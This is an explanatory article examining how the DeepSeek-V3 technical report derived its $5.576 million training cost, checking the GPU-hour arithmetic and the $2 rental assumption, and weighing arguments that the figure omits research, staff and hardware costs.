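# How the DeepSeek-V3 technical report calculated its $5.576 million training cost

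## What the report counted and how it reached $5.576 million

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to write new text. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in late December 2024 with a technical report on its design, training and test results. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, a model built on V3 that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) explains that both are "open weights" models, which anyone can download and build on, but that DeepSeek did not release the training data.

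The DeepSeek-V3 technical report put the cost of training the model at $5.576 million, which is low for a model that DeepSeek ranked close to the best closed models. DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed hourly rental price, rather than taking it from the company's accounts.

DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 GPUs (graphics processors), the chips that do the arithmetic of training. One GPU in use for one hour is a GPU-hour, so a cluster that size uses 49,152 GPU-hours a day. The GPUs were H800s, which the American company Nvidia made for the Chinese market. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's paper on its hardware, describes the H800 as similar to Nvidia's H100 but with slower links between the chips in a server, at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Nvidia cut the speed to comply with export rules.

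The number of GPU-hours needed to train a model depends on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) are in the training text and how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) are used to process each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, called its activated parameters, for any one token. Its "mixture of experts" design divides most of the model into blocks called experts and sends each token to a few of them. Within a layer, a token goes to eight of 256 experts, plus one that handles every token. The other experts do no computation for that token.

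### The table

Table 1 of the report lists the three stages of training separately. The first two columns of figures below are DeepSeek's. The other two are calculated from them by division, assuming each stage used all 2,048 chips.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Price at $2 an hour | Share of total | Time on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | 95.6% | 54.2 days |
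| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million | 4.3% | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million | 0.2% | 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million | | 56.7 days |

The three stages make up the final training run, which produced the model DeepSeek released. Pre-training accounts for nearly all of the cost, so the total is accurate only if the pre-training figure is.

### Pre-training

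In pre-training the model learns to predict the next token in ordinary text. The training software feeds it a batch of text, measures how wrong its predictions were, and adjusts the parameters slightly. One such adjustment is a step. DeepSeek-V3 went through 14.8 trillion tokens in this way, and DeepSeek states that each trillion took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on its cluster. Multiply the two:

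14.8 × 180,000 = 2,664,000 GPU-hours

This matches the table entry exactly. Divided across 2,048 chips, it comes to about 1,301 hours per chip, or 54 days, which is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that pre-training took less than two months.

DeepSeek more likely calculated the total by multiplying a speed by the number of tokens than by logging every GPU-hour of the run. The total in the table is exactly 14.8 times the rate of 180,000. If DeepSeek had logged the hours and divided by 14.8 to find the rate, any total from about 2,657,000 to 2,671,000 would have given a rate that rounds to 180,000. At the table's level of precision, that range contains about fifteen possible entries, only one of which is the exact product. If DeepSeek rounded the rate to the nearest ten thousand, there are about 150 possible entries. The text also gives the rate first and introduces the total with the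 word "Consequently", which suggests that DeepSeek calculated the total from the rate. This is an inference, because DeepSeek does not explain how it arrived at the entry.

The hardware paper adds some support. Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of wiring the cluster and measured the training speed of DeepSeek-V3 under each. With the wiring that DeepSeek had used for the model, 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. A day of the cluster is 49,152 GPU-hours, so:

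49,152 ÷ 0.2728 = about 180,200 GPU-hours per trillion tokens

The other wiring gave practically the same speed. These figures come from a network test rather than a log of the final run, so they don't establish how long that run took. They do show that the cluster needs 180,000 GPU hours to train on a trillion tokens when everything is working.

A real run has slower stretches. DeepSeek began pre-training with 3,072 sequences per step and raised the number to 15,360 over the first 469 billion tokens. In the network test, a full-sized step lasted 19.9 seconds, and the chips sat idle for about two of those seconds while waiting for one another. This idle time takes up a larger share of a smaller step, so the early tokens probably took more chip time per token than the later ones. Broken chips and restarts would also add hours. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return the model to an earlier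 state and repeat the work, which rules out one major source of delay but not ordinary interruptions.

At $2 per GPU-hour, running the whole cluster for a day costs $98,304, so a week of lost time would have added about $0.69 million, or 12% of the published total. If the entry was calculated from training speed, it may be somewhat low, but only many weeks of stoppages would have changed its order of magnitude.

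### Context extension

DeepSeek pre-trained the model on sequences of 4,096 tokens, or a few thousand words. Users want to give a model whole reports or long programs, so DeepSeek added a short stage to lengthen the inputs the model could handle. It used a method called YaRN, which changes how the model represents a token's position, and trained in two phases of 1,000 steps each. Each step contained 1,920 sequences of 32K (32,768) tokens in the first phase and 480 sequences of 128K (131,072) tokens in the second.

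Sequences in the second phase were four times as long and a quarter as many, so the two phases used the same amount of text:

- first phase: 1,000 × 1,920 × 32,768 = 62.9 billion tokens
- second phase: 1,000 × 480 × 131,072 = 62.9 billion tokens

The context extension stage used about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used in pre-training, but took 119,000 GPU-hours, more than 4% of the total. That is about 946,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, 5.3 times the pre-training rate.

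A full-sized pre-training step processed 62.9 million tokens (15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens each), the same number as a step of context extension. The pre-training step took about 20 seconds in the network test. If context extension ran on the whole cluster, its steps averaged about 105 seconds.

Long inputs take more computation per token because of attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the tokens before it. A token has on average about 2,000 tokens before it in a sequence of 4,096, and about 65,000 in a sequence of 131,072. The rest of the computation for each token is the same at any sequence length.

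The number of operations per token gives a rough estimate of how much of the difference this explains. Zhao and colleagues put the training work for DeepSeek-V3 at about 250 billion arithmetic operations per token, at a sequence length of 4,096. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per activated parameter per token, or 222 billion for 37 billion parameters. The remaining 28 billion would then be attention. With sequences eight times as long, attention grows to about 224 billion operations per token and the total to about 446 billion. With sequences 32 times as long, the total is about 1,118 billion. The average over the two phases is 782 billion, or 3.1 times the pre-training figure.

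Attention over longer sequences accounts for a threefold rise in cost, but the figures in the table work out to a fivefold rise. The chips may have run less efficiently on long sequences, which take up more memory and are harder to divide among GPUs, or the entry may include some overhead. DeepSeek does not break it down. The discrepancy hardly affects the price of the model, since the entire stage accounts for only $238,000 of the $5.576 million.

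### Post-training

A pre-trained model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and DeepSeek did this in two parts.

The first was fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. DeepSeek trained the model on 1.5 million examples for two epochs, or two passes through the full set. An internal version of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model generated the examples for mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. For writing, role-play and simple questions, an older DeepSeek model produced the answers and human annotators checked them.

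The second part was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. DeepSeek used fixed rules to score answers that could be checked that way, such as solutions to mathematics problems or programs that must pass tests. For other questions, it used a second model trained to judge answers.

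The table lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together as 5,000 GPU-hours, about two and a half hours on the full cluster, costing $10,000. This figure is harder to reconstruct than the other two because DeepSeek doesn't give the average length of the examples or the number of reinforcement-learning steps. As a rough check, 5,000 GPU-hours at the pre-training rate would process about 28 billion tokens. Two passes over 1.5 million examples make 3 million readings, so if fine-tuning used all the GPU-hours, each reading could be about 9,000 tokens long. Most example answers are shorter than that, which would leave some GPU-hours for reinforcement learning. How many it used is unclear, since the model has to generate its answers before it can learn from them, and generating text uses the chips differently from reading it.

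### From hours to dollars

DeepSeek reported training costs in GPU-hours before it reported them in dollars. Its May 2024 paper on DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of V3, gave "training costs" in thousands of GPU-hours per trillion tokens. An older model, DeepSeek 67B, needed 300,600 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and V2 needed 172,800. The Decoder's news article on the release, *DeepSeek-V2 is a Chinese flagship open source Mixture-of-Experts model*, gives this difference as a 42.5 percent saving in training costs. "Cost" in this sense measures how efficiently a design trains, so that two designs can be compared on the same hardware. That comparison doesn't need to include the research behind each design.

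The V3 report, like the V2 report, gives the training rate in GPU-hours per trillion tokens. V3 took 180,000, only 4% more than V2, although it needs 61% more arithmetic per token by Zhao and colleagues' count. The increase was this small partly because DeepSeek did much of the V3 arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster than the usual 16-bit ones.

What the V3 report added was a price. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour and applied this to all three stages:

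2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

The $2 per GPU hour is an assumed rental price, and DeepSeek labels it as one. The company describes the cluster as its own, so the total estimates what it would have cost someone else to rent the same chips for the same hours. It has no separate entry for salaries, data or buildings. Each 50-cent change in the assumed hourly price changes the total by $1.394 million.

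Other developers also report training cost as a single dollar figure, calculated by multiplying GPU-hours by a market rate. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open American models, describes this as a common practice and gives DeepSeek's $5.576 million as its example. It then uses the same method to price its own flagship model at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per H100-hour.

### The caveat and where it stands

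The dollar total appears in the introduction to the V3 report, just before the list of main contributions. DeepSeek gives the rate per trillion tokens, adds up the three stages, states the $2 assumption and arrives at $5.576 million. The next sentence says that these costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and exclude the costs of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data".

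"Official training" here means the final run. An ablation experiment is a test run that adds or removes one design choice to measure its effect; DeepSeek tried out its 8-bit arithmetic on two smaller models, for instance, before using it for V3. The sentence is plain, and nobody who reads the paragraph to its end can miss it. But it occurs only once, and DeepSeek mentions the cost of training in several other places:

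- The abstract gives 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for the model's "full training". It has no dollar figure and no caveat.
- The caption of the table gives the $2 assumption but not the exclusion of earlier research, so anyone who copies the table and its caption gets the dollar total without the caveat.
- The list of contributions gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training and about 0.1 million for the later stages, again without the caveat.
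- The conclusion repeats the 2.788 million GPU-hours and names the three stages. It has neither the dollars nor the caveat.

In the abstract, DeepSeek uses "full" to mean all three stages of the final run, as the conclusion makes clear, but someone who reads only the abstract could take it to mean everything the company spent computing time on.

The abstract does not give the cost in dollars, which has caused a different confusion. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on automatically evaluating AI research tools, describes a case where an AI fact-checker examined the claim that DeepSeek had trained V3 for about $5.6 million using "2,788M" GPU-hours. The fact-checker rightly rejected the number of hours, which was a thousand times too high, but it wrongly called the $5.6 million a "community-derived estimate" that the V3 report did not explicitly give. As evidence, it quoted the abstract's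 sentence on GPU-hours and a Medium article that multiplied those hours by $2. The human reviewer accepted the verdict because of the error in the hours, and the published comment on the case does not mention the mistake about the dollars.

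## The case that the figure is a fair price for the final run

People who defend the $5.576 million figure defend it only as the price of the final run. The analyst Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery on 27 January 2025 that "the burden of proof is on the doubters" for anyone who understands how V3 works. He called the total "a plausible number" for the final run, but added that nobody could replicate DeepSeek the company for that money.

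The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the number of activated parameters, tokens, chips and chip-hours, so readers can check the figure. Anyone who disagrees with the assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour can recalculate the cost with a different rate. The price is fair if the number of hours is about right for the work and $2 was a reasonable hourly rate for a chip.

### Whether the hours are enough for the work

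For V3's pre-training, the rule of thumb of six operations per activated parameter per token gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = about 3.29 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek's pre-training took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, or 9.59 billion seconds of chip time. Each chip therefore averaged about 343 trillion operations a second (343 teraflops).

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 rates the SXM version, used in large training servers, at 1,979 teraflops with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 with 8-bit numbers. Those ratings assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips half of the numbers. Ordinary training doesn't use it, so the actual maximums are half as high, about 989 and 1,979 teraflops. The same maximums apply to the H800. Zhao and colleagues state that DeepSeek has the SXM version. Nvidia slowed the H800's links and reduced its 64-bit arithmetic, which language models hardly need. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*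 also lists the H800's computing power as equal to the H100's.

At the reported GPU-hours, the chips delivered 35% of their 16-bit peak, or 17% of their 8-bit peak. These percentages would have been impossibly high if DeepSeek had left out most of the hours. Even at full 8-bit speed, the arithmetic would take about 461,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek reported nearly six times that.

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI computing, did the same calculation soon after the release of R1. It got 23% of the 8-bit peak because it assumed DeepSeek had the slower PCIe card version of the H800. Lenovo Press lists that card at 3,026 teraflops, or 1,513 without sparsity. With the SXM chips that DeepSeek later described, the share falls to 17%. Epoch judged the reported hours "if anything high" for a model with this design and found it more puzzling that the training had cost so much.

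Its explanation was the traffic between chips. The eight experts that process each token are mostly on other chips, so the cluster has to send 7,168 two-byte numbers to each expert, in each of 58 layers, for all 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 10²⁰ bytes in total. Epoch calculated that these transfers alone would take more than 11 days at 50 gigabytes a second per chip. The experts' results then have to come back, and there is similar traffic when the training software calculates how to adjust the parameters. Without countermeasures, communication could have taken longer than the whole run actually took.

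To reduce the effect of this traffic, DeepSeek overlapped it with computation and limited each token to experts in at most four servers, which let more of the traffic use the faster links inside a server. It also set aside up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to move data. Those units did no training arithmetic, which is one reason the chips ran so far below their peak.

Zhao and colleagues measured 385 teraflops per chip in their network test, or 39% of the 16-bit peak. They also give 432 teraflops, or 44%, under an older convention that counts attention to later tokens, which the model doesn't use. Their count of 250 billion operations per token, which includes attention, and the hours in the report together imply 386 teraflops per chip. DeepSeek's figures are therefore consistent with one another, though all of them come from DeepSeek.

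*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's training software, reports an outside measurement of 368 teraflops per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100s with 8-bit arithmetic. That is 4% or 15% slower than DeepSeek's result, depending on how the measurement counts attention. At that speed, pre-training would take between 2.8 and 3.1 million GPU-hours and cost $5.6 million to $6.3 million, compared with DeepSeek's $5.3 million. DeepSeek's software would have had to be somewhat faster than Nvidia's, on chips with slower links. That is believable because the cost difference is small and DeepSeek tuned everything for one model on one cluster.

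More such measurements are now possible because MLCommons (2026), the industry body behind the MLPerf speed tests, has added DeepSeek-V3 pre-training to those tests. The new test uses sequences as long as DeepSeek's and steps at least as large as DeepSeek's full-sized ones. It covers only a small part of training, so it can check the speed of the run but not its length.

Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, instead used a general formula for models of this type and got 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Press called the agreement with DeepSeek "remarkably good", but some of it is luck, because two choices in the calculation partly offset each other. Press assumed that most of the training used sequences of 32,000 tokens, but DeepSeek used 4,096 throughout pre-training, and with that length the formula gives only 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Press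 also counted a multiplication and the addition that goes with it as one operation, where chip makers count two. Counting two doubles the result to 3.7 × 10²⁴, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' count.

With both corrections, pre-training would take 3.4 million GPU-hours at the chip speed Press assumed, 300 teraflops, and 2.6 million at the 385 teraflops DeepSeek measured.

The amount of training text is harder to check than the speed. Anyone can count V3's parameters, as Epoch did from the model's configuration file, but without the training data, outsiders must rely on DeepSeek's figure of 14.8 trillion tokens. If DeepSeek trained on 20% more tokens than it reported, pre-training would have taken about 20% more hours.

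### Comparison with Llama 3.1

The hours looked low mainly because other developers had reported far more. Willison's blog post *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, from the week of the release, compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train that model, 11 times as many as V3 took, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly the same amount of text. At $2 an hour, Llama's training would cost about $62 million.

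Nearly all of the elevenfold gap comes from the design of the two models. Llama 3.1 405B is a "dense" model, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Zhao and colleagues put its training at 2,448 billion operations per token, 9.8 times as many as V3's. The hours and tokens imply that Meta's chips averaged about 331 teraflops and DeepSeek's about 386, which is only 17% higher even though DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic.

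The more surprising claim is that V3 could match or beat Llama on benchmarks with a tenth of the training computation. Epoch made a similar comparison with a smaller Meta model, Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much computation as V3 and scored well below it. Epoch attributed the difference to better algorithms and perhaps better data. Anyone can download V3 and test its performance without trusting DeepSeek's account of the cost.

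Comparisons with closed models are much weaker. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* examined two remarks that people often compare with the $5.6 million figure. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that a current model cost $100 million to train. Neither explained what the sum included. If it included research, salaries or failed runs, it is not comparable with the price of GPU-hours for one run.

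### Whether $2 an hour is reasonable

At three different rents, the final run would cost:

| Rent per GPU-hour | Price of the final run |
|---|---|
| $1 | $2.788 million |
| $2 | $5.576 million |
| $3 | $8.364 million |

Lee, in *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?*, estimated in early 2025 that H100s cost about $1.75 to $2.50 an hour on long reservations. At those rates, the run would cost $4.9 million to $7.0 million. The estimate is for a different chip and was made a few months after the run, and a customer who wanted 2,048 chips for only two months might have had to pay more. Rates in China could also have differed. The Next Platform, in *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*, repeated the $2 figure but said it had "no idea" whether that was the going rate in China.

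If a company owns its chips rather than renting them, the cost of one run depends on the purchase price, how many years the chips stay in use, and how much of that time they are busy. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, put the market price of an H100 at about $30,000. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost $61 million, eleven times the published figure. But the final run used the chips for only 57 days, and they could still be used afterwards.

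The cost of owning the chips can be compared with renting by spreading the purchase price over their working life. Zhao and colleagues' cost table gives about $4,390 per chip for the type of network DeepSeek built. Adding Lambert's $30,000 per chip brings the total to about 98 cents an hour over four years of constant use, or nearly $2 per hour of use if the chips are idle half the time. These figures exclude servers, electricity and buildings.

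Press assumed that a GPU costs $10,000 a year, mostly for the purchase, and that running it could add 50% to 100%. That works out at $1.14 an hour without running costs. With them, the rate is $1.71 to $2.28 an hour, which puts the final run at $4.8 million to $6.4 million. These estimates are rough, but a rent of $2 an hour falls within the range.

DeepSeek used the same price, $2 per chip per hour, in March 2025, when it published the cost of serving its models to users. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives this cost as $87,072 a day, which is 1,814 chips running for 24 hours at that price. This shows that DeepSeek priced its chips consistently, but it isn't evidence that anyone paid $2. DeepSeek also benefits from a low rent in both calculations, because it makes training look cheaper and serving look more profitable.

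### Doubts about the GPU-hours

Some people doubted the hours themselves. The Next Platform, for instance, remarked on the "mere" 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training.

The fine-tuning would fit within the 5,000 GPU-hours reported for post-training even if V3's examples were as long as the 8,000 tokens that Epoch assumed for a later round of fine-tuning on R1's long written reasoning. At that length, it would take about 4,300 GPU-hours and leave about 700 for reinforcement learning. The full 5,000 would be far too few for the kind of training that produced R1. Epoch estimated that going from V3 to R1 took about $1 million of GPU time, which is 500,000 GPU-hours at $2 each. V3 didn't need to repeat that work because it learned to reason from examples that an R1 model had written. The 5,000 hours don't include the computing used to train that R1 model.

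The post-training entry is therefore possible if V3's own reinforcement learning was short. Even if post-training took ten times as long, the price of the final run would rise by only $90,000, or 1.6%.

A more serious suspicion was that DeepSeek had understated the hours to hide how many chips it had, or which kind. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Thompson guessed the number came from an earlier post by the analyst Dylan Patel, who had written "over 50k Hopper GPUs". Hopper is Nvidia's name for a generation of chips, including the H800, which DeepSeek could buy legally for a time.

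Owning more chips would not make the published figure wrong, because GPU-hours measure use. If DeepSeek had spread the same work over 10,000 H800s at the same efficiency, it would have finished in under 12 days, and the price would still have been $5.576 million. Secretly using H100s wouldn't have changed the cost much, since they have the same computing power and Lee estimates their rent at close to $2 per GPU-hour. Thompson also thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had used them, because it had put so much work into getting around the H800's slow links, which a company with plenty of H100s would have had little reason to do.

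The Next Platform objected on different grounds. It was "very skeptical" that DeepSeek had trained V3 from scratch on only 2,048 chips, and said this would be hard to accept until someone else repeated the run. It also suspected that the cluster's network cards ran at only 100 gigabits a second, or perhaps 200. Zhao and colleagues later gave the speed as 400 gigabits a second, with one card for each chip, which makes the reported training speed easier to believe. The measurement on 1,024 H100s also answers part of the objection, because it shows that other engineers could train V3 almost as fast per chip on a cluster half the size. Only a full repeat of the run with comparable data would show whether training on 14.8 trillion tokens at that speed produces a model as good as V3.

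The final run could have cost several times more than reported only if DeepSeek had run its chips far more slowly than it measured, trained on several times as much text, or paid several times the rent. Epoch concluded that there was "no evidence they are underreporting costs".

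## The case that the figure says little about what the model cost to develop

The $5.576 million covers 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek needed a great deal more to make V3, as it acknowledges in its own caveat to the figure. Critics of the figure disagree mainly about how much more, with estimates ranging from a few times to a few hundred times the published total. The largest estimates count the costs of the whole company rather than those of the model.

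### What the figure leaves out

According to the report's caveat, the figure excludes the cost of prior research and ablation experiments. The prior research includes the work on V2's main design ideas, which V3 reuses. One of them is multi-head latent attention, which compresses what the model has to keep in memory about earlier tokens. SemiAnalysis writes that a whole team spent several months developing it.

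The total also omits several costs that the caveat does not mention:

- **Staff.** The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* credits well over 100 researchers and engineers, about 30 data annotators and nearly 20 people in business and compliance.
- **Training data.** DeepSeek had to collect and clean 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and it gives neither hours nor a price for that work.
- **Example answers.** R1 and DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the answers used in fine-tuning, which takes chip time. The cost table prices only training.
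- **Models that produced data.** For areas such as code and mathematics, DeepSeek first trained a separate "expert model", using fine-tuning and hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. These models then generated V3's examples. (They have nothing to do with the experts inside V3.)
- **Hardware outside the final run.** DeepSeek had to pay for its chips when they were idle or doing other work.

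Hardware is the easiest of these costs to count twice. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* objects that DeepSeek did not rent its servers, and SemiAnalysis lists the cost of owning the hardware among the exclusions. But a rent of $2 an hour already covers part of that cost for the final run, so adding the full price of the cluster would count that part twice.

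Writing the example answers was probably cheap. If the 1.5 million examples averaged 8,000 tokens, they contained 12 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the pre-training text. Generating a token takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on it, though chips do it much less efficiently. Even if a model of V3's size wrote ten answers for every one DeepSeek kept, and the chips ran at a tenth of their training efficiency, the answers would have cost only about $144,000. Training the models that wrote them could have cost more. Epoch AI estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost $1 million, which gives an idea of the scale, although DeepSeek used an earlier R1 model to help train V3.

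### A lower bound from DeepSeek's own experiments

DeepSeek published the sizes of some of its test models and the amount of text it trained them on, so readers can estimate part of the cost that the caveat excludes.

The DeepSeek-V3 technical report describes three large sets of tests. The first compared models with and without multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict the next two tokens instead of one. The second compared two ways of spreading tokens evenly among the experts. The third compared 8-bit arithmetic with 16-bit. DeepSeek ran each comparison on a small model and a larger one.

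For each pair of test runs, the table below multiplies activated parameters by tokens and gives the result as a share of the same product for V3's pre-training. It then applies that share to the pre-training price of $5.328 million to estimate the pair's cost.

| Test | Runs | Activated parameters | Tokens per run | Share of V3's pre-training | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction, small | 2 | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 1.2% | $62,000 |
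| Multi-token prediction, large | 2 | 20.9 billion | 540 billion | 4.1% | $220,000 |
| Balancing of experts, small | 2 | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 1.2% | $62,000 |
| Balancing of experts, large | 2 | 20.9 billion | 578 billion | 4.4% | $235,000 |
| **First eight runs** | 8 | | | 10.9% | $579,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, small | 2 | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 1.2% | $62,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, large | 2 | 20.9 billion | about 900 billion | 6.9% | $366,000 |
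| **All twelve runs** | 12 | | | 18.9% | $1,007,000 |

The first eight runs are separate models, since their benchmark scores all differ. The last four are less certain because DeepSeek gives only their total sizes, about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. These sizes are close enough to those of the other test models to suggest the same activated parameters. Some of the small ones could also be the same runs as in the other tests, since their size and token count match. The safe minimum is therefore the $579,000 for the first eight.

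Even that estimate assumes the test runs were as efficient as V3's final run, and they probably weren't. The large test models were almost the same size as V2, which took about 1.7 times as many GPU-hours per activated parameter as V3 for the same amount of text. At V2's rate, the first eight runs would have cost about $1.0 million and all twelve about $1.7 million.

The remaining tests in the report add little to the cost. In one, a small model trained with a coarser form of 8-bit arithmetic failed after about 300 billion tokens, which cost about $7,000. DeepSeek also compared three balancing methods on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, but the report doesn't give token counts. If each of those six models had been trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and used every parameter for every token, together they would have cost about $155,000 at V3's efficiency.

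Including all the experiments that DeepSeek describes in enough detail to price would thus raise the cost from $5.6 million to between $6.2 million and $7.5 million. If V3 cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, nearly all of the difference must come from work that the report does not itemise. There was surely some such work, because technical reports usually present the comparisons that justify a final design and leave out most of the ideas that failed.

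### How many experiments there might have been

Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the research institute Ai2, estimated in Interconnects that V3's unlisted pre-training experiments likely used two to four times the amount of computing in the report. At $2 per GPU-hour, those experiments would cost $11 million to $22 million, or $17 million to $28 million with the final run included.

The estimate is based on how laboratories usually work. They try an idea on small models, check how the results change with size, and train at full scale only when they are fairly sure of the outcome. Lambert describes thousands of runs on models of 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, each trained on between the "Chinchilla optimal" amount of text (about 20 tokens per parameter) and a trillion tokens. Lambert also says that Ai2 fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a post-training recipe for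 Tülu 3, and an account like DeepSeek's would include only one of them.

This description is consistent with almost any total. At V3's efficiency, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens costs about $200, so a thousand such runs would cost $200,000. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens costs about $68,000, so a thousand of those runs would cost $68 million. Lambert's range would cover between 160 and 330 of the larger runs. The range is a reasonable guess from someone who does this work, but Lambert had no records of DeepSeek's experiments and does not derive the multiple from a count of them.

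DeepSeek could have found enough chips for two to four times the reported GPU-hours. That much computing would occupy the 2,048-chip cluster for 113 to 227 days. V3 came out less than eight months after V2, and its final run took almost two of those months, so 227 days of work would have required other chips or an earlier start. SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had access to about 20,000 H800s and H100s, which could do the same work in 12 to 23 days.

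Lambert's multiple covers only pre-training experiments, not staff pay or projects that supplied V3 with material, such as the early R1 model. Lambert put the cost of the report's 139 technical authors at easily more than $10 million a year. Ten million dollars is only about $72,000 per person, which looks low for a company that, according to SemiAnalysis, allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. Even at $10 million, a year of the technical team's pay would be nearly twice the price of the final run.

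### What the whole company spent

Lambert's better-known estimate is much larger, at about $500 million for a year of operating DeepSeek. Hardware is the largest part. Lambert thought the company's GPUs would have cost more than $1 billion at the H100's market price of $30,000, which implies at least 33,000 chips. Electricity for a cluster of 10,000 or more GPUs would add over $10 million a year, and staff another $10 million or more.

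These components don't add up to $500 million without further assumptions. Spread over four years, $1 billion of chips costs $250 million a year, and electricity and pay bring the sum to $270 million. Lambert's figures are all minimums, so the true sum could be higher, but Lambert doesn't show the remaining steps. The number of chips is also doubtful, because Lambert cites estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 "A100 equivalent" GPUs, but the calculation uses the price of the H100, a newer and faster chip.

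SemiAnalysis published an estimate on 31 January 2025, based on its own research into chip supplies. It was confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. It also put total capital spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate the clusters. The $1.6 billion figure has changed since publication; Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek?* (2025), published the next day, reported it as $1.3 billion.

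The gap between $500 million and $1.6 billion may come from which chips SemiAnalysis counted. At $30,000 each, the 20,000 H800s and H100s would cost $600 million, and all 50,000 Hopper chips that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek could use would cost $1.5 billion. The other 30,000 would be mostly H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. SemiAnalysis describes many of those as still on order in January 2025, so they can't have been used to train V3.

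SemiAnalysis also mistakenly describes the $6 million as the GPU cost of the pre-training run alone. The total in DeepSeek's table includes context extension and post-training, but those two stages account for only $248,000, so the mistake doesn't weaken the argument that the final run was just one of many development costs.

More importantly, neither $500 million a year nor $1.6 billion of servers is the cost of V3. SemiAnalysis itself says that DeepSeek shared its GPUs with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded and financed it, and that the two used them for trading, serving users, training and research. DeepSeek also developed several other models in 2024. If it did have 20,000 H800s and H100s, they could supply about 175 million GPU-hours a year. V3's final run would use 1.6% of that, or 8% with Lambert's highest estimate for the experiments added. Counting all the hardware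 as a cost of V3 would therefore include the other 92% of the capacity, which was available for other work.

Counting more than 8% could still be reasonable, because a laboratory needs spare chips to try ideas quickly, and DeepSeek could not have hired its researchers for only the weeks they spent on V3. How much of this shared cost belongs to one model depends on the accounting convention, and one convention could give a figure many times larger than another.

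In a January 2025 essay, which the forum post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* quotes at length, Anthropic's Dario Amodei denied that DeepSeek could "do for $6M what cost US AI companies billions". He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, had cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $20 million to $40 million for a comparable final run, Sonnet cost four to seven times as much as V3, rather than hundreds of times. The ratio is rough because Amodei declined to give an exact number. He also had a stake in the matter, since he headed a competitor and was arguing in the same essay for tighter limits on chip sales to China. But he was right that the comparison sets the $5.6 million cost of one DeepSeek run against everything American companies spent.

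### What DeepSeek's finances add

More than a year later, in August 2026, The Information published some of DeepSeek's financial figures in *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*, citing two people with knowledge of the company's finances. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 summarised the article in *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), including the spending on AI infrastructure, which covers renting servers and buying chips and other equipment. The dollar amounts below use The Information's exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

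| | 2025 | January to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 1.2 billion yuan ($179 million) | 11 billion yuan ($1.64 billion) |
| Revenue | about 48 million yuan ($7 million) | 475 million yuan ($71 million) |
| Net loss | 935 million yuan ($139 million) | 715 million yuan ($106 million) |

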